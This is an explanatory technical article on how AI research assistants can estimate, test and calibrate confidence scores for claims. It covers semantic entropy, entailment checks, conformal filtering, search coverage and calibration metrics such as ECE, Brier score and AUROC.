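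All of these systems had studies or review data to work from. Tayebi Arasteh instead gave 22 open-weight models only a claim and asked them to grade the evidence behind it. The models that returned usable grades were right about 22% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The test was rough, because most of the reference grades came from an automatic quality score for single trials, and the largest model had only 70 billion parameters. The result is still a good reason to distrust a grade that a chatbot produces from a claim alone, without the retrieved papers that a research assistant has.

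Explicit rules seem to help. When Xie and colleagues moved some of the rule-based steps from ordinary program code to the language model, agreement on the five problems fell from 80.2% to 68.8%. The GRADE Working Group is developing an official tool, GRADErater. According to *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026), it also follows written decision rules, under human oversight, and generative AI features will come later. The first version is still being evaluated.

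### One score for the answer or one for each claim

A developer who has chosen a target still has to decide how much text each score should cover. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and that the claims are independent, meaning a mistake in one doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. For a summary with forty such claims, it is about 13%. To have a 95% chance that all forty are right, each claim would need an almost 99.9% chance of being right.

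A score for a whole answer therefore needs its own definition. The ten-claim answer should score 60% if the score means "every claim is right" and 95% if it means "a typical claim is right". If it means "the main conclusion is right", the score could be anything, because a mistake in a background detail may not affect the conclusion.

Real claims are rarely independent. If all ten depend on the same reading of one paper, they may be right or wrong together, in which case the chance that all are right rises to 95%. If no two mistakes occur in the same answer, it falls to 50%. A developer who knows only the ten separate scores can't tell where between 50% and 95% that chance lies. Xie and colleagues traced one case of dependence in which a system reported 58 poor outcomes in a stroke trial instead of 36, and the wrong number carried through the statistical calculations into the finished manuscript.

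Scoring each claim separately avoids the problem of combining several claims into one score. GRADE is a precedent, because reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence separately for each important outcome. For example, the same napping trials could provide moderate-certainty evidence about mood and low-certainty evidence about memory.

Splitting an answer into claims takes care. "A daily nap improves memory and mood" contains two claims. If each independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that both are right is 81%. Claims can also build on each other, as in "Because napping improves memory, it may delay dementia." Mastrandrea and colleagues advise rating the cause and the effect separately here. Suppose there is a 55% chance that napping improves memory and, if it does, a 40% chance that it delays dementia. The chance that both are true is then 22%. A reader who saw only the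 40% would need to know that it applies only if napping improves memory.

Where and when a score should appear depends on which of the four targets it measures. Source support belongs next to each claim, where the reader can check it. Certainty of evidence suits the few main findings that rest on several studies, and coverage needs to appear only once for each search. A probability that a claim is true would be the most useful number, but a company should show one only for the kinds of questions where it has checked its scores against settled answers.

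## Estimating confidence from the model and its sources

A research assistant can base a confidence score on how its language model behaves or on what its sources contain. Signals from the model include token probabilities, the confidence rating it generates when prompted, and how consistent its repeated answers are. To use the sources, the assistant checks each claim against the passage it cites. Researchers developed these methods before 2025, mostly for models that answer from memory, and several work less well when the model answers from search results.

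Many studies compare methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only discrimination, so even a method with a high AUROC needs calibration before anyone reads its scores as percentages.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of the picked tokens gives the probability of the whole answer:

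P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

This formula penalises longer answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer scores 0.59 and a twenty-token answer scores 0.12. Developers often correct for this by taking the nth root of the product for an n-token answer, which gives 0.9 for both.

The method costs almost nothing, because the model calculates the probabilities anyway. The developer does need access to them, and some companies withhold them.

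Its typical failure is that the probability describes the wording and not the claim. A model that always answers that naps help memory might split its probability between "improves", "boosts" and "benefits", which lowers the score although the meaning never changes. The score can also be far too high. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters that answered D to a multiple-choice question, with a probability of practically 100%, when the right answer was B. Five further samples gave D, A, B, D and C. (The researchers presumably drew them with different settings, since a token with a probability near 100% would otherwise have come up almost every time.)

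A variant called P(True) measures confidence in the claim more directly. The developer shows the model its answer, along with several alternatives it produced, and asks whether the answer is (a) true or (b) false. The score is the probability the model assigns to the token "a".

### Asking the model for a number

The developer can also ask the model how confident it is. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) used a separate request that began "State your confidence as an integer between 0 and 100", and a program then read the number from the reply. This method takes one short extra request and works with any model, including one that doesn't reveal its token probabilities.

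The confidence a model states is usually too high, although training can reduce the problem. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested recent models as question-answering agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of about 98 but was right about 82% of the time. Almost all of its scores fell between 90 and 100, so they did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave a wider range of scores and was close to calibrated, though mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. The share of confident mistakes depends on how strictly the answers are marked, but a substantial number remained under every marking scheme.

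Numbers seem to be an especially bad format for models to state their confidence in. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to choose a number, usually 5, which meant "certain". In some tests in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the average token probability for the same answers. Some replies contained no readable number.

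*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) points out that stated scores also cluster on a few values. If 30 of the 40 claims in a summary score 95, a reader with time to check only five of those 30 can't use the scores to choose which. The developer can ask the model several times and average the scores, which breaks some of the ties but multiplies the cost.

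### Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning

A model that makes up an answer will often make up a different one next time. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked the same question repeatedly about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one.

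Semantic entropy turns this kind of disagreement into a number. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, describe three steps:

1. **Sample.** The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.
2. **Group.** A language model sorts the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be true as well.
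3. **Measure the spread.** The entropy is zero if all the answers are in one group, and it grows as they spread over more groups.

The formula is

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of group c, and the sum runs over all groups. The standard version works out each share from the token probabilities of the answers. A simpler version just counts the answers in each group. It needs no token probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performs about as well.

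Suppose a model answers the question about napping ten times. (The numbers are invented.) Seven answers are that naps improve memory, two are that they have no effect, and one is that they harm it. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give ln 10, or about 2.30. A score of "70%", shown to the reader because seven of the ten answers agree, would measure how often the model repeats itself. Finding out how often the model is right at that level of agreement requires comparing its answers with known ones.

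Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy calculated from wording alone. These were open-weight models from 2023, and they answered without source passages. Farquhar and colleagues left the passages out because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them.

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, plus the work of comparing them. Long texts take even more, because two versions of a report may cover different points without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split biographies written by GPT-4 into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. At two questions per claim, a summary with 40 claims would need 240 extra answers.

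Grouping can fail when answers contain extra details. When a model was asked for the capital of Australia, several of its samples correctly named Canberra but added made-up details. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) reports that the entropy was near its maximum because the longer answers did not follow from the short one. Extracting a short answer from each sample before grouping solved this. The problem matters for literature summaries, where almost every answer contains extra details.

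A more serious failure occurs when the model makes the same mistake every time. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 on questions about common misconceptions, which models learn from people and repeat consistently. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) found many answers with practically zero entropy, some correct and some hallucinated. Both papers also tested probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is correct. Probes scored between 0.77 and 0.92 on the misconceptions, and combining a probe with an entropy measure usually worked better than either alone. But developers need access to the model's internals to build a probe, and a similar classifier in Farquhar and colleagues' tests performed worse when the questions differed from its training data.

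### Checking each claim against its passage

An entailment model, also called a natural language inference model, takes two texts and estimates whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. To check a citation, the tool gives the model the cited passage and the claim, then uses the probability of "supports" as the score. For example, if the claim is about napping and memory in people over 65 but the passage about napping and memory describes university students, a good entailment model should return "neither".

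The developer has to decide how much of a document to compare with a claim at once. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tried whole documents and single sentences. Under their strictest rule, one contradicting sentence was enough to reject a claim. Comparing the claim with the whole document worked at least as well as giving a much larger language model the document and asking it to score the claim.

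Entailment models also need less computation. Chen and colleagues estimate that one with 184 million parameters needs about a thirtieth of the computation of gpt-oss-20b for the same amount of text. They estimate that the overall saving is more than 100-fold, probably because the larger model scored each claim five times. Repeated scoring did help, and numerical scores worked better than yes-or-no verdicts. The scores a model states can therefore be useful for ranking claims even if they are too high to read as probabilities.

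The check tests only whether a source supports a claim, so a claim that accurately repeats a flawed study will pass. Entailment models are also sensitive to format. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, putting a question and its answer into a simple template made an entailment model fail to detect that nearly identical answers meant the same thing.

### How retrieval upsets these methods

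Suppose the top result of a search on napping is a content-farm page that says "Napping doubles memory in older adults", and the model answers ten times that napping doubles memory. The semantic entropy is zero because every answer relies on the same page. The token probabilities are high because copying a sentence leaves little choice of words, and the model will probably state high confidence too. The entailment check also correctly gives a high score, since the page does support the claim. Because all four methods depend on the same bad page, their agreement isn't strong evidence that the claim is true, though a developer might take it as such.

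Retrieval often improves answers, so lower uncertainty is partly justified. In *URAG* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty in retrieval-augmented generation, Llama 3.1 8B was right about scientific claims 45% of the time without retrieval, 72% with the best retrieval method, and 42% with the worst. A good confidence score would have to fall when the retrieved text does more harm than good, as with the worst method here.

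*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) tests whether existing scores do this. The paper sets out five axioms, or rules for how uncertainty should change when a model answers a question first without a document and then with one. It then applies seven methods, including semantic entropy and measures based on token probabilities, to Llama 2 and Mistral models with about 7 billion parameters.

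| What happens to the answer | What the document does | What uncertainty should do | Did existing methods comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Supports it | Fall | Mostly |
| Stays the same | Contradicts it | Rise | Mostly not |
| Changes from wrong to right | Supports the new answer | Fall | Mostly |
| Changes from right to wrong | Contradicts the new answer | Rise | Mostly not |
| Stays the same | Is unrelated | Stay about the same | Sometimes |

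The methods complied where uncertainty should fall and failed where it should rise. A method that simply reported less uncertainty whenever it saw a document would produce the same pattern, and the averages suggest that something close to this happened. On one question set, the average semantic entropy of Mistral's answers was 5.66 without a document and 3.26 with the right one. With a deliberately irrelevant document it was 3.73, so about 80% of the drop occurred even when the document was useless. (These values come from a different version of the formula and are not comparable with the 0.80 in the napping example.)

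Soudani and colleagues also propose correcting the uncertainty by multiplying it by a factor. The factor depends on whether the model gives the same answer with and without the document, and on whether the document supports each answer (an entailment check). In the best version, full agreement and support cut the uncertainty to a fifth, and a complete lack of both raises it by 20%. The correction increased the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.67 to 0.76 on questions from Google users. Nearly all the weight in the factor is on whether the document supports the final answer.

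The axioms assume that the document is correct and doesn't contradict itself, which is reasonable for a test but not for the web. A score that followed the axioms perfectly would still mark the false claim on the content-farm page as trustworthy.

Stated confidence has similar problems. *NOVA* (2026) gave models a correct passage, either alone or with two others that contradicted it or were irrelevant. When the added passages contradicted the correct one, the models made more mistakes, but their average confidence stayed about the same. Irrelevant passages raised their average confidence. A research assistant that adds more search results to a prompt may therefore become more confident even when those results contain no relevant information.

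Newer methods try to measure uncertainty in the search as well as in the answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that deliberately changes the queries, the retrieved documents and the model's reasoning, then checks whether the answer stays the same. In the napping example, a search for "daytime sleep and recall in older adults" might find a real trial and reveal a disagreement that ten readings of one page had missed. This is much slower than sampling more text because the tool has to repeat parts of its search.

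Another approach measures conflict between sources directly. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) combines the evidence from several sources into one estimate and can abstain when they disagree. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.122, compared with 0.245 for plain retrieval-augmented generation. It declined to answer in 68% of the cases where it should have, while the plain system declined in 8%. Measuring conflict does not catch a mistake that all the sources repeat.

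### Scoring the claims in a long report

Before any of these methods can work on a long report, a language model must split the text into claims. Each claim gets its own score, and the tool can then delete claims with low scores, flag them or search for better evidence.

Splitting a sentence into claims easily loses context. The sentence "In a small trial, nappers remembered more words, and the effect lasted six months" might become "The effect lasted six months", which no entailment model can check because it doesn't identify the effect or the trial. Dropping "in a small trial" also makes the claim stronger than the original sentence. A developer should have the model write each claim so that it makes sense alone and keeps its qualifications.

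Deleting weak claims can mislead even if everything that remains is true. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) includes a GPT-4 answer about John Estes that listed four people of that name and warned that it wasn't clear which one the user meant. Filtering removed the warning and everyone except the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes. In a literature summary, the same process might remove the only sentence about a study that found no effect. Flagging is safer because the reader can still see the claims the tool scored as weak.

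### A deep research agent that scores claims as it writes

In *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026) built a deep research agent that scores claims as it works. A planner divides the topic into sections, a researcher finds evidence for each, and a writer adds the introduction and conclusion. GPT-4o does the planning and writing. The researcher uses a separate model that works out what information it needs, searches, reads a result, and repeats these steps until it has an answer.

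That model updates its confidence as it works. The score comes from a prediction head, a small added component that reads the model's internal state. Earlier training rewarded the model for both accurate answers and suitable confidence. In the finished report, scores above 6 mean high confidence and those below 4 mean low confidence. Yuan and colleagues explain that the score reflects how well the evidence supports a conclusion and does not directly estimate the probability that the answer is correct.

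An agent's confidence can rise without new information. In one published run, on the investment principles of the Chinese businessman Duan Yongping, the agent's confidence was 3 after the first search. It rose to 8 after the agent opened a result, but the "document" contained only the sentence that had already appeared in the search results.

The scores in the finished report are also hard to interpret. One claim that Yuan and colleagues describe as high-confidence is that Warren Buffett looks for companies with lasting competitive advantages, such as Coca-Cola. In the report, the principle scored 5, but the passage on Coca-Cola scored 3.

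| Test | The agent | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult science questions (accuracy, higher is better) | 61.62% | 54.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Search questions (normalised calibration error, lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.36 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 0.39 for GPT-4o |
| Research reports (overall quality, higher is better) | 34.13 | 48.92 for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research |

The calibration error is the lowest of the seven models compared, by a small margin, but it is still large. It was also measured on answers to separate questions. Nobody checked whether claims that score 8 in a finished report are right more often than claims that score 3, which readers of the report would need to know.

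Yuan and colleagues did not measure trust, although they write in the abstract that the method "significantly increases user trust". The paper has no user study, only a few case studies that show the agent's output alongside reports from Perplexity and Doubao. Their work shows that it is technically possible to score each claim in a long report, but not yet that the scores are accurate or help anyone.

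### Conformal filtering

A tool that deletes weak claims needs a cutoff. Conformal filtering chooses one from past answers, in a way that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It works with any scoring method. In an invented example, a developer wants at least 90% of summaries to contain no false claims:

1. The developer collects 99 earlier summaries, splits them into claims and has experts mark each claim as true or false.
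2. The tool scores every claim.
3. For each summary, the developer writes down the highest score that any false claim received. If two false claims scored 0.35 and 0.62, the number for that summary is 0.62, because a cutoff there would have removed both.
4. The developer sorts the 99 numbers from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, which happens to be 0.71.
5. From then on, the tool deletes every claim that scores 0.71 or less.

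A new summary also has a highest-scoring false claim, even if nobody knows which one it is. If the new summary comes from the same pool as the other 99, that claim's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. There is a 90% chance that the score is among the lowest 90, in which case the cutoff removes all of the summary's false claims. In general, with n earlier answers and an accepted error rate of α, the developer sets the cutoff at the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

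Mohri and Hashimoto introduced the method for language models and tested it on GPT-4, scoring each claim by how often it reappeared in five other answers. Fewer than a third of GPT-4's short biographies were free of errors. Filtering out low-scoring claims raised that share to about 80% while keeping roughly half of the claims.

The guarantee applies to the average over all questions, not to any particular answer. If four fifths of a tool's questions were on easy topics, it could meet a 90% target with 97% on those and 62% on the hard ones. The guarantee is also an average over the possible sets of earlier answers used to set the cutoff. Mohri and Hashimoto used only 25 answers for each cutoff, and the actual rate varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so a tool with a target of 80% might easily have ended up at 71% or 89%.

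The guarantee covers either source support or truth, depending on which one the experts checked when they marked the claims. An empty answer also satisfies the guarantee, because it contains no false claims.

Empty answers are common. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, applied conformal filtering to an agent that could search up to three times per question. With a target of 95%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna produced these results:

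| Questions | Answers with at least one claim left | Claims kept | Fully supported, among answers with a claim left |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 51% | 43% | 96% |
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| Natural Questions (real Google searches) | 17% | 11% | 89% |

On the real Google searches, the filter removed every claim from the answers to 83% of the questions. If these empty answers count as successes, about 98% of answers met the standard, which is above the target. When users did receive an answer, there was only an 89% chance that every claim in it was supported. That is far better than the 65% without filtering, but below the 95% that users would probably expect.

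The small sample is part of the problem. With only 30 earlier answers and a 95% target, the formula selects the highest of the 30 numbers, so the worst answer sets the cutoff. The score was also weak because it measured how similar a passage was to the search query and to the claim, and similar texts can contradict each other. A score that more reliably separated true claims from false ones would allow a lower cutoff and keep more of the text. A newer model alone didn't help, since the much older Llama 3.1 8B kept slightly more answers than GPT-6 Luna on all three sets.

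The guarantee fails when new questions or answers differ from those used to set the cutoff. Chen and colleagues set the cutoff with claims written by GPT-4, then applied it to answers from other models. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most noticeably in mathematics. When they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, the share dropped sharply. Adding similar false claims to the answers used to set the cutoff restored the guarantee, but many more answers were left empty.

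Such changes are routine for a commercial research assistant, because companies replace their models, users bring new topics, and the web changes every day. A company that advertises a conformal guarantee would have to keep grading recent answers and resetting the cutoff, and it should state which kinds of questions the guarantee covers.

### Estimating what the search missed

None of these methods can score a study that the search never found. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap with a benchmark that measures coverage and tests whether models can estimate it.

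Real questions don't come with a complete list of relevant studies, so SeekerGym treats one comprehensive document as the whole topic. The benchmark uses 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 surveys of machine learning research, divided into passages. An agent sees only the abstract and writes queries to find the rest. Each query returns the passages whose embeddings are similar enough to its own. Coverage is the share of all passages the agent has found by the end.

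The best agents found 42.5% of the passages in the Wikipedia articles and 29.2% in the surveys. For most models, results ranged from under 20% to over 60% depending on the topic. Agents did better when their notes contained each passage only once than when they kept a record of every query and result. With the full record, their queries soon became repetitive.

To test the estimates, Kim and colleagues gave six models identical sets of passages and asked each one what share of the document it had. Four of the six did worse than someone who always guessed the average. All of them overestimated coverage when they had almost nothing, and Gemini 2.0 Flash often reported a nearly complete search at that point.

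Kim and colleagues then used the conformal method to put a range around each estimate. They compared earlier estimates with the true coverage and chose a margin wide enough to include the true value 90% of the time. For the Wikipedia articles, the margin ranged from 38 to 74 percentage points, depending on the model. Even with the best model, gpt-oss-120b, an estimate of 60% means the true coverage is probably between 22% and 98%.

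A tool can still use such a range to decide when to stop searching. If a user wants at least half of the relevant material, the tool should continue until the lower end of the range reaches 50%. With a margin of 38 points, that requires an estimate of 88%. The agents found so little that most searches would run out of time first, and the tool could then report that it had not reached the user's target.

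The six models were fairly small or old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may have narrower margins. More importantly, a margin calculated from Wikipedia articles would not apply to a research literature, so a company would have to calculate its own, for example from published systematic reviews.

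## Testing and correcting the calibration of a score

The only way to find out whether a research assistant's scores are calibrated is to check a large sample of scored claims. If the scores are too high, the developer can use the same sample to correct them.

### Running a calibration test

A company could test the scores in its research assistant in four steps:

1. **Sample real questions.** The company draws questions at random from those its users ask.
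2. **Score the claims.** The tool answers each question and gives every claim in the answer a score.
3. **Judge the claims blind.** Experts mark each claim as right or wrong without seeing its score, because a judge who sees "95%" may not look as hard for a mistake.
4. **Group and compare.** The company groups claims with similar scores, then compares the average score in each group with the share of claims that were right.

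Unusually hard test questions make a tool look more overconfident than it is in ordinary use. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, which contributors could submit only if leading models couldn't reliably answer them. A model that fails every question in such a test will look overconfident even if it is well calibrated on everything else.

It is also better to take a few claims from each of many summaries than forty claims from one, because mistakes within a summary are often related.

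Some answers will lack a usable score, and leaving them out can bias the results in the tool's favor. In a test with four options per question, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. Otherwise, a model that refused the hardest questions would have looked better calibrated than it was.

Accuracy measured on a small group of claims is imprecise. If seven out of ten claims in a group are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. If 70 out of 100 are right, the range narrows to about 60% to 78%, provided that the claims are independent.

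Errors in marking the answers can make a tool seem confidently wrong more often than it is. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* marked answers with a program that looked for the expected text or number. The program rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". When the models had to search a folder full of irrelevant documents, 72% of their apparent mistakes came with a stated confidence of 80 or more. Under a provisional correction of the marking, that share fell to about 50%.

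### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Suppose experts have judged 20 claims. The tool gave ten of them a score of 0.9, and seven of those were right. It gave the other ten a score of 0.6, and five of those were right.

A reliability diagram plots such results as points. The horizontal axis is the average score in each group, and the vertical axis is the share of claims that were right. If the score is perfectly calibrated, all the points lie on the diagonal. Here they are at (0.9, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.5), both below the diagonal, so the tool is overconfident in both groups.

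**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average distance between confidence and accuracy, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |conf_b − acc_b|

For each group b, n_b is the number of claims, conf_b the average score and acc_b the share that were right. N is the total number of claims. In the example,

ECE = (10/20) × |0.9 − 0.7| + (10/20) × |0.6 − 0.5| = 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15

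**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between each score and what happened:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the score of claim i, and yᵢ is 1 if the claim was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. The 20 claims give

Brier = (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9² + 5 × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6²) / 20 = 5.10 / 20 = 0.255

The three wrong claims with a score of 0.9 contribute nearly half of the total, because squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Glenn Brier proposed the measure in 1950 for weather forecasts. On average, a forecaster gets the best result by reporting what they believe. If a claim has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for a score of 0.7 and 0.25 for a score of 0.9.

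**AUROC**, the measure of discrimination, compares every right claim with every wrong one and counts ties as half:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right claim scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Pairing each of the 12 right claims with each of the 8 wrong ones gives 96 pairs. The right claim has the higher score in 35 pairs, and the scores tie in 46. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (35 + 23) / 96, or about 0.60.

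Now suppose the tool had simply given all 20 claims a score of 0.6. Twelve of the 20 are right, which is exactly 60%.

| Scores | ECE (lower is better) | Brier (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for ten claims, 0.6 for ten | 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 for every claim | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

The constant score has the better ECE and Brier score, but only the original scores help a reader decide which claims to check. A reader who checks the ten lower-scored claims will find five of the eight mistakes, compared with an average of four for ten claims chosen at random.

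The constant score has the better Brier score because the measure reflects both calibration and discrimination. Separating the claims into two groups lowers the Brier score by 0.01 from the constant score's 0.24, but overconfidence raises it by 0.025, to 0.255. A score with the same discrimination and no overconfidence would reach 0.23, better than either.

ECE also depends on how the company groups the claims. Suppose ten claims score 0.9 and seven are right, while ten others score 0.6 and eight are right. With two groups, the ECE is 0.20. If the company puts all 20 into one group, the average score and the accuracy are both 0.75, and the ECE drops to zero. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) relies mainly on the Brier score and a similar measure, both to avoid this problem and to keep a constant score from looking better than it is. However, a constant score can still look too good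 on the Brier score, as the first example shows, so a company should also publish the AUROC and the reliability diagram.

### What search does to confidence

Early tests found larger calibration errors in search agents than in models without tools, even though the agents could look things up. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that this was the result on both BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions for web-browsing agents that OpenAI published in April 2025, and a similar benchmark.

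Xuan and colleagues then tested whether all tools have this effect. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, either a search tool for factual questions or a code interpreter for mathematics problems. The model answered without the tool, with the tool, and with the tool after being trained to use it. The table shows its average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three settings, where its confidence should be low.

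| Questions | Tool | Without the tool | With the tool | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less confident in them. Search also raised its accuracy on Natural Questions from 15.5% to 34.3%, and training raised it further to 43.1%. More confidence overall was therefore reasonable, but not on the questions it still got wrong.

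Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. The model then seems to treat having searched as a reason for confidence, and to treat passages as evidence merely because they share words with the question. In the napping example, a search for a trial in people over 65 might return ten articles about naps, none reporting such a trial.

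The effect also appears in much larger models. *Look It Up* (2025) measured ECE with and without web search:

| Model | ECE without search | ECE with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

Search improved accuracy overall, but all four models became overconfident. A developer who tests a model's calibration without search can't assume the result still applies after adding a search tool.

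Search can also help. *TimeSeek* (2026), a test of forecasting agents, found that search consistently helped with questions about the economy and sports, but often made no difference or did harm in politics, science and technology. It also cites a 2025 study in which search improved calibration on general questions. The effect probably depends on whether the web contains a clear answer, and it often doesn't for the open questions people bring to a research assistant.

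An overconfident agent's scores can still help a user decide which answers to discard. *BrowseConf* (2025) tested agents on BrowseComp and found that, even in the best result, only 53% of answers with a stated confidence of 90–94% were right. Almost no answers with a stated confidence below 70% were right, while accuracy for those above 95% was more than twice the overall average.

### Recent figures for frontier models

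Calibration on very hard questions has improved, though it was very poor at first. When Scale Labs first published results for *Humanity's Last Exam*, the models got fewer than 10% of the questions right and had calibration errors above 80%. On the current leaderboard, the best model gets about 55% right, and the reported errors among the top ten range from 20% to 57%. The test uses a root-mean-square error, which squares the gaps before averaging them, so large gaps count for more. For the 20 invented claims, the root-mean-square error would be about 16%, compared with an ECE of 15%.

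A model can achieve some of this improvement just by answering more questions correctly, with no change in its confidence scores. If its score is always 95%, its calibration error is 85 points when it gets 10% of the questions right and 40 points when it gets 55% right. The most accurate model has nearly twice the calibration error of the second most accurate, so a company can't identify the best-calibrated model from accuracy alone.

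A frontier model can still be extremely overconfident on open research problems. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 100 open conjectures in geometry. The model gave itself an average 62% chance of resolving a conjecture and succeeded about 10% of the time. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351, while answering "10%" every time would have scored about 0.09. The model did tend to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it went on to resolve.

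Results are much better on multiple-choice questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, behind Google's older 2.5 models, so a newer model isn't necessarily better calibrated.

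*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* tested two models on a task closer to the work of a research assistant. The models had to find answers in a folder of financial documents, most of them irrelevant. Each model answered all 41 questions three times.

| Stated confidence | Fable 5: answers | Fable 5: right | GPT-5.6-sol: answers | GPT-5.6-sol: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | 6 | 17% | 0 | – |
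| 60–79 | 5 | 100% | 2 | 0% |
| 80–89 | 26 | 65% | 3 | 33% |
| 90–100 | 81 | 89% | 118 | 81% |

With these groups, the ECE is about 0.10 for Fable 5 and 0.19 for GPT-5.6-sol. A reader who checked only the answers that scored below 90 would have found 14 of Fable 5's 23 mistakes, but only 4 of GPT-5.6-sol's 26. Fable 5 got all five answers in the 60–79 group right, but five answers are too few to reliably predict how it would do on other questions.

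*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured agents' confidence at several points during runs of up to 50 steps. In some cases the agents became overconfident only late in a run, which an average over the whole run would have hidden. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a simple baseline based only on the current step number. A company should therefore report calibration separately for short and long searches.

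### Why forecasting bots do better

Forecasting shows that AI systems can search the web and still produce good probabilities. Metaculus runs forecasting tournaments in which bots and professional forecasters estimate the probability of future events, such as a company filing for a stock market listing by a certain date. Metaculus describes in-house bots that search for news, make five forecasts with the same instructions and submit a combined figure. Under these instructions, the model must consider what would happen if nothing changed, then describe one way the event could happen and one way it could fail to happen.

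Metaculus then scores the probabilities against what happened. If an event occurs, the bots' score compared with the professionals' is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

For example, if the bots gave the event 50% and the professionals gave it 60%, the bots score about −18. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots averaged −20 per question. By summer 2026, the best bots had almost closed the gap, as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A team of the top ten averaged −0.26 against ten professionals, a difference that was far from statistically significant. A team of all 274 bots still trailed, averaging −12.08.

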